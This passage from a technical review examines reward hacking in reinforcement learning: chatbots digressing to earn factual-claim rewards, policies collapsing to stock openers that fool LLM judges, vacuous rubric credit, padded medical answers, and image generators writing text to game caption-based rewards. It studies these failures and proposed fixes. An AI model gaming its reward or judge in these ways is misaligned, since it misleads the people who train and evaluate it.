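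Adding the relevance term to that reward raised the win rate from 36.9% to 51.8%. Precision fell by 7.4 percentage points, and the number of true claims per answer fell by 5.5. Some of the apparent gain in factual accuracy had therefore come from choosing easier subjects. When the weight on detail rose to 0.1, the win rate dropped below 50% again, as the worked example suggests.

Chen and colleagues set λ to 0 for their main model, which left only two parts in its reward. The model made 23% more true claims than the original and was preferred slightly more often, but its win rate on the hardest of the six question sets was below half, at 47.1%.

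The win rate measures overall helpfulness and can fall for reasons other than irrelevance. Chen and colleagues also did no human evaluation, because checking long answers by hand is expensive. The evidence that irrelevant facts caused the decline is mainly their own reading of the answers and the recovery after they added the relevance term.

### Errors in the relevance judge

The original Llama 3.1 8B acted as the judge for the relevance term. It wrote its own answer to the question, then chose between that and the policy's answer, picking whichever it judged better. It could therefore favour a polished but irrelevant answer, or prefer its own answer to a better one. Its verdict also covered general quality, so the term doesn't measure relevance alone.

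When the judge makes errors, the relevance term needs a larger weight μ. On average, the term favours the on-topic answer by μ(p − q), where p is the probability that the judge prefers the on-topic answer to the reference and q is the same probability for the off-topic answer. In the example with λ = 0.1, μ must exceed 0.40 if the judge is perfect, and 1.0 if p is 0.7 and q is 0.3. If p and q are equal, the term favours neither answer on average, so no weight is large enough.

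If the judge is consistently biased towards answers with many facts, q could even exceed p, and the term would then reward the digression. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk of overlooking such errors by evaluating with GPT-4o, which had not supplied the training reward. The improvement under GPT-4o is evidence that the policy had not just learned to score well with the smaller judge.

### Adding or multiplying

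Kim and Seo multiplied the parts of their reward, while Chen and colleagues added them. When the parts are added, enough detail can make up for a lack of relevance. Multiplying them gives almost no reward to an answer whose relevance is close to zero, however long it is, but doubling an answer's length still makes up for halving its relevance.

Multiplication also makes a yes-or-no judge's errors more harmful. If Chen and colleagues had multiplied the other terms by the judge's verdict, the immigration-law answer would have received no reward once the judge rejected it. But an accurate answer about Wildes would also have received no reward if the judge had wrongly rejected it, instead of losing only 0.1.

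*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a simpler reward of 1 if retrieved documents support everything in the answer and 0 otherwise. A long list of true facts earns no more than a short one, which removes the incentive to add detail. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses this reward and Chen and colleagues' combined reward as baselines.

The yes-or-no reward can still favour changing the subject if off-topic answers are more often error-free. Suppose a policy gives 990 on-topic answers and 10 off-topic ones, and 99 of the on-topic answers and 8 of the off-topic ones are error-free. If training leaves only the error-free answers, the off-topic share rises from 1% to 7.5%. A KL penalty keeps error-free answers to the same question in their original proportions to one another, but it does not prevent this rise.

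Other researchers add a separate score for general quality. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines its factual reward with a preference-trained reward model and a length penalty, whereas Kim and Seo use a length bonus. A rubric can leave the same gap if it lists the facts an answer should contain but has no criterion for staying on topic.

### Scoring how much of the prompt an answer reflects

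*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds relevance into a reward model while it learns from preferences. Its method, CARP, measures how well a program can reconstruct the prompt from the answer. For instance, it should be hard to work out from an answer about immigration law that the question was about Leon Wildes.

CARP works in the following steps:

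1. Lu and colleagues collect 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a text by a small number of active features, converts each answer into a vector u.
3. A decoder learns to predict the prompt's vector x from u.
4. The decoder's squared error becomes the answer's Semantic Alignment Score (SAS), where a lower score means a closer match to the prompt.
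5. The reward model trains on human preferences, with an adjustment for the difference in SAS between the preferred and rejected answers.

Using several answers to each prompt helps the decoder ignore style. The answers share the subject of the prompt but differ in length, politeness and wording, so only the shared part helps to predict the prompt. Lu and colleagues prove that the score suppresses style under certain assumptions, including that style is independent of the prompt. That assumption is doubtful, because requests for poems and requests for code lead to different styles.

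In the last step, the adjustment has the same effect in theory as subtracting a multiple of SAS from the ordinary reward:

r_CARP(x, y) = r(x, y) − k · SAS(x, y)

An answer that reveals little about its prompt therefore gets a lower reward, and k controls the size of the deduction.

To test the method, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite each good answer in three ways: a longer version, a shortened version of that longer one, and a longer version that drifted slightly off topic. The table shows how often reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 scored the long on-topic version above the off-topic one, and how often they scored the short version above the long on-topic one.

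| Reward model | On-topic over off-topic | Short over long |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, ordinary training | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| 2B, CARP | 56.4% | 48.2% |
| 9B, ordinary training | 50.0% | 24.6% |
| 9B, CARP | 64.2% | 48.0% |

CARP almost removed the preference for length, bringing the score close to the 50% expected from a model indifferent between two versions with the same content. It also improved detection of off-topic answers, but the larger model still chose the off-topic version more than a third of the time.

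These answers were much harder to reject than those in SynRel. When the question was why the Kardashians are famous, the off-topic answer still discussed the family but drifted into celebrity culture and how social media affects public figures. This is more like the digression into immigration law than SynRel's answers about an unrelated entity are.

The improvement on broader tests was smaller. CARP raised the larger model's accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8% on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. When Lu and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of eight answers, the win rate against GPT-4 did not change, but the length-corrected win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%.

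SAS also makes systematic errors. A refusal of a dangerous request can look off-topic, while a harmful answer closely matches the request. To reduce this problem, Lu and colleagues switched off the adjustment for about 7% of the training pairs, but the larger model's accuracy on safety questions still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. They also warn that false answers on the right topic may score well, so SAS could not replace the fact-checking in Chen and colleagues' reward.

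Lu and colleagues did not train a policy on the new reward model, so it is unknown whether a policy would exploit it. A policy might copy the question, which is the behaviour Kim and Seo found, because a copy contains everything the decoder needs to reconstruct the question. A copy might not get the best possible score, since the decoder learned only from real answers, but nothing in the method specifically penalises copying.

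## Language-model judges that give credit for missing content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy stopped answering questions and wrote only a stock opener, usually "Thought Process:". The judge marked these responses correct, even though it had the correct answer and only had to check whether each response matched it.

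### The collapse to stock openers

The policy in that run was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The judge was a model from the same family, about ten times as large. It received each of 30,000 training questions along with the reference answer and the policy's response. It then output YES, which gave a reward of 1, or NO, which gave 0.

During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the reference policy rose sharply, unlike in a run that did not collapse. Zhao and colleagues gave the collapsed policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and nearly all the rest with similar phrases. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct, so the problem was not visible in the reward.

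Stopping after the opener gets more reward on average if the judge accepts bare openers more often than it accepts the policy's real attempts. Suppose it accepts 90% of openers and 60% of real attempts. While openers are rare, the average acceptance rate is about 60%, so each opener has an average advantage of about 0.3. The policy probably already began many of its solutions with these openers, so it only had to learn to stop there.

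The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this. Its coefficient β was 0.01. Under the exp(r/β) rule, an extra reward of 0.3 therefore multiplies an output's odds by e³⁰, or about ten trillion. The run also rescaled its rewards, so this figure is only a rough guide.

### Ten empty responses

Zhao and colleagues then tested many judges on five sets of questions, three of them in mathematics, using ten responses that contained no answer. These included a blank space, a colon and openers in four languages. The judges' standard instructions were to output NO if a response was unclear or incomplete.

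The table shows how often judges accepted the empty responses, on average and for the worst combination of response and question set. The last column shows how well the judges agreed with people on ordinary responses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
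| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |

These models are all old now, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current judges. The mismatch between the columns is more informative. Qwen2.5 72B agreed with people more closely than the 7B version did, but it accepted empty responses about five times as often. Tests on ordinary responses can't reveal this weakness because hardly any of those responses are empty.

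Larger judges in the Qwen2.5 family were often more vulnerable. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty responses, but its verdicts on ordinary responses were almost unrelated to human judgments. The rate of accepting empty responses rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. As a partial test, they removed the question from the judge's instructions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 72B model's error rate fell from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete. Removing the question is impractical when the judge needs it to tell whether two differently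 worded answers mean the same thing.

Giving the judges more computation did not reliably reduce their errors either. When they reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, the 72B model's average error rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the 7B model's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Training a judge on truncated answers

To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences typically introduce a solution without solving any of the problem. The researchers labelled them all NO, added them to an existing set of 160,000 graded responses, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the combined data. They call the resulting models Master-RMs.

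The 7B Master-RM accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case, although none appeared in its training data. Its agreement with people was 0.90, so it had not simply learned to output NO more often.

Most of the average improvement came from the original 160,000 examples. An earlier judge, fine-tuned from the same 7B model on those examples alone, already had an average error rate of 1.1%. The truncated answers mattered more in the worst case, which is important because a policy needs only one phrase that fools the judge. They cut the worst-case error rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

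Blocking known phrases would not be enough. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to three of their openers, and GPT-4o accepted one of the new phrases on half of the GSM8K questions. The Master-RM tests also used fixed responses, whereas a policy in training would keep sampling new ones. Zhao and colleagues studied only openers, and they note that phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the work, could cause similar errors.

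### Vacuous credit

A person would notice a response that says only "Thought Process:", but credit for missing content is harder to notice when the answer is long and fluent. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for cases where a judge marks a rubric criterion as met although the answer completely omits the information or action that the criterion requires.

In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The judge marks this criterion as met, even though the answer never asks. The answer mentions that guidelines differ between regions but doesn't give a schedule.

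For a rubric in which every criterion rewards something desirable, the reward R and the vacuous part of it v are

R = Σ w_k m_k / Σ w_k

v = Σ w_k m_k e_k / Σ w_k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, m_k is 1 if the judge marks it as met, and e_k is 1 if the required content is entirely absent. Subtracting v from R removes the vacuous credit. v doesn't count partial omissions, so it understates the judge's total error.

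Fan and Yoon trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They used GPT-4o mini as the judge in one run and GPT-5.4 mini in another. In both runs, the reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

They then tested whether the judges' verdicts depended on the required content. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit deleted everything the criterion required but kept the generic statements. The control edit deleted generic statements and kept the required content. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

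| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the required content reduced the credit GPT-4o mini gave by only 11 percentage points more than deleting filler did. GPT-5.4 mini was more sensitive, but it still gave credit in more than two-thirds of cases. If GPT-5.5 failed to delete some of the required content, these figures overstate the error. They also measure only how judges react to missing content, not how often a policy omits it. A separate audit by a stronger model found vacuous credit throughout training.

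### How one undeserved mark reverses an update

Fan and Yoon also replayed groups of answers recorded during training, with the undeserved credit removed. They found that removing a single mark can change the sign of an answer's advantage, but they do not report how often this happens.

Suppose four answers to the same question have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The mean is 0.525, so the last answer is 0.075 above it. If 0.3 of that answer's reward was credit for missing content, the correct rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is then 0.45, and the last answer is 0.15 below it.

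The other three answers also change sign, from −0.025 with the undeserved credit to +0.05 without it. The mistake therefore rewards the incomplete answer and penalises three better ones. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the incomplete answer's advantage is +1.7 with the credit and −1.7 without it, so the faulty update is as strong as the correct one would have been.

### Separate scores for content and evidence

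Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, asks the judge for three scores between 0 and 1 on each criterion. They measure whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

If the judge gives the stent answer 0.9 for satisfaction but 0 for coverage, the answer gets no credit. An answer that states the wrong number can score well on coverage, but a low satisfaction score limits its credit.

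All three scores come from the same judge, so the method relies on the judge detecting omissions when prompted about them directly. MetaRubric adds a partly independent check, in which a small model tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer. MetaRubric also revises unclear criteria during training. For example, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location", which is harder to satisfy with a general remark.

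A 4-billion-parameter model scored 8.8 on the hard portion of HealthBench before training, 10.6 after ordinary GRPO and 13.0 after MetaRubric. Turning off MetaRubric's evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, and freezing the criteria's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 13.3 without MetaRubric's changes. Each result comes from one training run, so these differences are weak evidence about which part of the method matters.

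### Judge error and gaps in the rubric

A policy can also get worse when the judge applies the rubric correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judge errors, where the judge gives credit for a criterion the answer doesn't meet, from rubric gaps, where no criterion penalises a fault in the answer.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model, in others. On answers the model gave before this training, GPT-4o mini agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% in each field.

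To measure judge error during training, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

They also had a language model classify all 53,447 undeserved marks. The most common errors were:

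- The criterion required several things and the answer contained only some of them (32.9%).
- The answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim (21.1%).
- The judge inferred a claim that the answer never stated (17.9%).
- The answer made the main claim without the required reason, contrast or qualification (16.6%).

In the second kind of error, the judge effectively measures relevance when the criterion is alignment. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both.

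### When correct grading still favours worse answers

To study gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the medical run with the stronger judge. The three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's, first with the rubric and then without it. With the rubric, they chose the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they chose the original model's on 78.4%.

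The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria for including a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria for being correct or avoiding something carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than anticipating every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase of any category.

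This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the policy with a more balanced rubric. Their instructions to the panel may also have favoured the original model, because the panel had to rate concision and relevance separately and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Some patients might prefer the more complete answer. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, although language models also judged correctness.

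Judge error made the decline worse. In a comparison of all the runs, the overall medical rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, still made some mistakes, so the remaining decline can't all be due to gaps in the rubric.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of this decline to how a program adds up the criteria. In a weighted sum, an answer can miss the most important criterion and make up the points by meeting easy ones.

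The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with an ordinary summed rubric. They scored coverage on criteria written for each HealthBench question, and appropriateness on separate physician-written criteria that they kept out of training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model gave a 10,900-character answer that failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in text.

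The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, a smaller change than paraphrasing produced.

Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency or explaining possible causes. A group earns credit only if the answer meets all of its criteria:

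R = Σ W_g s_g / Σ W_g

W_g is the total weight of the criteria in group g, and s_g is 1 if all of them are met and 0 otherwise. Each group also has a failure clause, which describes a fault that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

A hypothetical rubric for the baby with a fever has six criteria of equal weight. Three concern urgency: asking the baby's age, listing warning signs and saying when to seek emergency care. The other three concern home care: fluids, clothing and taking the temperature.

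| Answer | Sum of criteria | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| All three urgency criteria, no home care | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two home-care criteria, no emergency advice but both other urgency criteria | 0.67 | 0 |
| All three home-care criteria, no emergency advice but both other urgency criteria | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Under the sum, both answers without emergency advice score higher than the one that handles the urgency correctly. With grouping, the second answer scores zero, but the third still ties with the first because it completes the home-care group and the program still adds the group scores together.

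### What grouping fixes and what it leaves

The researchers compared ProRubric with several other changes to the reward. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 |
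| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Sum, with an added scope criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric, with an added scope criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost in appropriateness. Making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of the loss, so length alone doesn't explain it. A strong KL penalty kept appropriateness at 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4 because the policy barely changed.

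A single overall score for the whole list worked as well as ProRubric, so the benefit doesn't depend on requiring every criterion in a group to hold. In all the successful rewards, no small criterion earns points by itself.

The scope criterion was whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the user. Adding it to the ordinary sum recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping did, and combining it with ProRubric recovered 17.1. This supports both Mahmoud and colleagues' view that missing criteria matter and the argument about summing. But the added criterion closely resembles what the physician criteria measure, so improvement on those criteria is unsurprising. The researchers leave it out of ProRubric for that reason.

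Even with ProRubric, the policy's answers remained far less appropriate than the original model's. They averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training, because completing another group of criteria still increased the reward. Putting all the criteria in one group would remove that incentive, but it also weakens learning. When the researchers tried it, every answer got the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets of sampled answers, which gave each answer in those sets an advantage of zero.

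Grouping was less effective in science, where the criteria often require a derivation and can't be satisfied by mentioning a term. Training on the sum lowered a broader measure of appropriateness by 11.2 points there. ProRubric recovered 7.5 of those points, but grouping the original wording recovered only 2.6 in the one run tested.

Grouping also does not correct the judge's errors. The researchers compared a judge from the same family as the training judge with a stronger one on the physician criteria. Before training, the first judge passed answers that the stronger judge failed on 27.5% of criteria. After training on the summed rubric, the figure was about 45%.

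Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, avoided the collapse. The researchers used a public collection of answers, each with the highest rubric score out of six samples. The model scored 66.3 for appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench, although it lost more than five points on separate tests of medical and scientific knowledge. The rubric scores only determined which existing answers were included, so the model could not search for new ways to raise its score.

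## Image generators rewarded for matching the prompt

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) rewarded an image generator when another model's description of its pictures matched the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to add text resembling the requested number instead of drawing that many animals. One picture had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

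### Writing the number

The generator was Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. Black and colleagues treated each of the 50 steps as an action and gave a reward only for the finished picture. They computed it as follows:

1. LLaVA, a vision-language model, answers a question about the picture, such as "what is happening in this image?"
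2. BERTScore, a program that compares texts by meaning, measures how much of the prompt LLaVA's answer covers.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward for that prompt and divides by the standard deviation.

For each word in the prompt, BERTScore finds the most similar word in the description, then averages these similarities:

recall = (1/n) · Σ_i max_j sim(p_i, d_j)

Here p_i is a word of the prompt, d_j is a word of the description, and n is the number of words in the prompt. Unlike the cosine similarity used in the games, this score compares two texts, and the picture affects it only through LLaVA's description. If the prompt asks for six turtles and LLaVA describes a picture of eight as "six turtles", the picture gets full marks. Extra words in the description hardly matter, because the score depends only on how well the description matches each word of the prompt.

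Descriptions of six and eight turtles probably get similar scores because they differ only in the number, but the division in step 3 can still turn the small difference in scores into a large advantage.

Written words influence LLaVA because it receives pictures through CLIP's image encoder, which responds to writing as well as to objects. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a unit in CLIP that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Researchers call the use of writing to mislead such a model a typographic attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* gives an example in which CLIP identified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten "iPod" note on the apple. According to *QuISE* (2026), newer vision-language models still tend to treat writing in a picture as evidence of what the picture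 shows.

The same kind of reward also taught useful behaviour. The original generator never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", but training on many similar prompts made its pictures match them much better. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest this happened because animals doing human activities appear mostly in illustrations, or because LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily. The change of style would be an effect of the judge's errors only under the second explanation.

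The researchers had no general remedy for the counting problem. For each method, they looked through the saved versions of the model by hand and used the last one saved before the quality of its images declined.

### What three rewards taught

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared different kinds of reward on Janus-Pro, an image generator from DeepSeek. They trained it separately on three scores:

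- The Human Preference Score (HPS) comes from a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between pictures.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector, checks for the objects that the prompt requests.
- A prompt-match judge, which is a fine-tuned multimodal language model, assesses whether the picture as a whole matches the prompt.

They also trained it on HPS and the detector together. In each run they tracked several scores that were not part of the reward.

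| Reward | Change in the pictures | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Saturated colours, striking backgrounds | HPS, aesthetic quality | Object detection, prompt match |
| Object detector | Simple scenes centred on objects | Object detection | HPS, aesthetic and technical quality |
| Prompt-match judge | Simple scenes centred on objects | Prompt match | HPS, aesthetic and technical quality |
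| HPS and detector | Still saturated and unrealistic | More moderate gains in both | None consistently |

The HPS run was the least stable, and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 of the planned 3,000 steps. Three broader measures of quality and prompt match did not improve consistently under any reward.

The style an image generator learns also depends on which preference score it is trained on. *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) found that training on a version of HPS produced abnormal lighting and exaggerated highlights, while PickScore, another preference model, led to darker tones and fine, busy textures. In a user study, people preferred pictures from a method with slightly lower reward scores in about 70% of comparisons.

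HPS favours bright colours, so a lower score may only mean that a picture became plainer, not worse. The physical defects are stronger evidence that quality fell. Under every reward, Janus-Pro drew distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and mixed-up bodies, including a human body merged with a bear's head.

### Pairs with and without defects

To test whether the scorers penalised such defects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible defects. The table shows how often each scorer gave the clean picture a higher score. In the accuracy column, a tie counts as half a correct answer.

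| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Defective picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Prompt-match judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |

HPS, the detector and the prompt-match judge had similar accuracy but made different errors. HPS never tied and scored the defective picture higher almost half the time. The detector tied on 143 pairs, including one of a bird above scissors in which both pictures got the maximum score of 1.0. When its scores differed, the clean picture scored higher 78% of the time.

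A tie matters because training depends only on differences in reward. Suppose a prompt asks for a horse beside a barn, and a detector gives a picture 1 if it finds both and 0 otherwise. For four sampled pictures, GRPO produces these advantages:

| Picture | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal horse, barn | 1 | +1 |
| Six-legged horse, barn | 1 | +1 |
| Normal horse, no barn | 0 | −1 |
| Normal horse, no barn | 0 | −1 |

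If a reward model can't detect a defect, training won't discourage it, however long training continues. For example, an image of a six-legged horse is reinforced as strongly as an image of a normal one.

Defects can become more common even when they aren't rewarded, if they tend to occur in pictures that score well. Suppose 60% of pictures containing both objects have defects, compared with 20% of other pictures, perhaps because drawing two objects is harder. If training raises the share of pictures with both objects from 50% to 90%, the share with defects rises from 40% to 56%.

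*GDRO* (2026) shows such ties with another training method. Several images received the maximum task reward, although some had lost most of their detail. On prompts from GenEval, a test of whether the requested objects are present, a separate score for prompt match rose as the reward hacking got worse. A second measure of the same property would therefore have made the problem look like progress, as it did for Kim and Seo's chatbot.

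Scorers that rarely give two images the same score have a different weakness, because normalisation enlarges even tiny differences in score. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes earlier work that traced reward hacking in image generators to these enlarged differences.

### A score for visible defects

Hong and colleagues then built a separate score for defects, ArtifactReward. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing vision-language model, and asks it whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" relative to the two possible answers:

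R = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

They used about 200 labelled pictures to improve the question put to the vision-language model, without retraining the model itself. A language model examined cases that the vision-language model got wrong with the current question, explained the errors and wrote new versions of the question. A program kept the versions that led the vision-language model to give the correct answers the highest probability, and the process repeated. The first question was a single sentence about artifacts that look unrealistic. The final one also mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

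ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs (80% accuracy), tied in two and scored it lower in 39. *ArtifactLens* (2026) likewise found that a few hundred labels are enough to adapt vision-language models to detect artifacts.

The next table shows the results of Hong and colleagues adding ArtifactReward to the training of the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro. GPT-4o rated pictures generated from WISE, a set of prompts that require some general knowledge. Consistency measures how well a picture matches the prompt's meaning.

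| Reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Detector | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Detector and ArtifactReward | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Prompt-match judge | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Prompt-match judge and ArtifactReward | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
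| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in all four cases, by 0.06 to 0.19, but lowered aesthetic quality in three of them. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic quality to less exaggerated colour.

Despite the pictures of merged bodies, training without ArtifactReward didn't always lower realism. Training on HPS alone lowered it while raising aesthetic quality, but training on the prompt-match judge or the mixture raised it slightly. In the smaller, 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, all four rewards raised realism. A reward that ignores defects can therefore still improve a weak generator overall. GPT-4o may have missed some defects, so its ratings don't establish how common they were.

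ArtifactReward is itself a proxy. It was wrong on 39 of the 202 pairs, and a policy could learn whatever those errors have in common. Its question also leaves out the user's prompt, so a flawless picture of the wrong object would score well, and it can therefore only supplement a reward for matching the prompt.

### Replacing one score with explicit rules

A single preference score can also hide which part of a prompt an image fails to match. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, a later preference model in the HPS series, the generator added a person the prompt didn't mention. The image still got a high HPSv3 score and did well on explicit rules about visual quality, but it did badly on rules about structure and prompt details.

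Kao and colleagues learned such rules from 256 pairs of pictures with a record of which one people preferred:

1. A vision-language model explains each preference and turns the explanation into general rules.
2. A judge gives the probability that each picture satisfies each rule.
3. A statistical model gives each rule a weight according to how well it predicts people's choices, and removes rules that add little.
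4. The vision-language model examines pairs that the remaining rules rank wrongly and proposes new rules.

After ten rounds, they kept the best set of up to about 20 rules. A picture's reward is the weighted sum

r = Σ w_j p_j

where p_j is the probability that the picture satisfies rule j and w_j is the rule's weight.

The rules also reduced ties. When the judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored pictures one at a time without rules, it gave the preferred picture the higher score in only 26.5% of benchmark pairs. The results imply that it tied on another 63%. With the learned rules, it chose correctly in 62.5% of pairs, slightly more often than when it compared two pictures directly.

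Kao and colleagues then used the rules to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The scores below measure how well its pictures followed short and long prompts in two benchmarks. AutoRule is an earlier method that gives every rule the same weight.

| Reward | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
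| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

HPSv3 raised the score on one benchmark and lowered it on the other, while the two sets of rules, AutoRule and AutoRubric-T2I, raised both. AutoRubric-T2I was less than a point better than AutoRule in three of the four columns, so most of the improvement over HPSv3 came from having explicit rules. In a survey of 30 people that covered only 20 prompts, participants chose the AutoRubric-T2I picture from four options 44.8% of the time.

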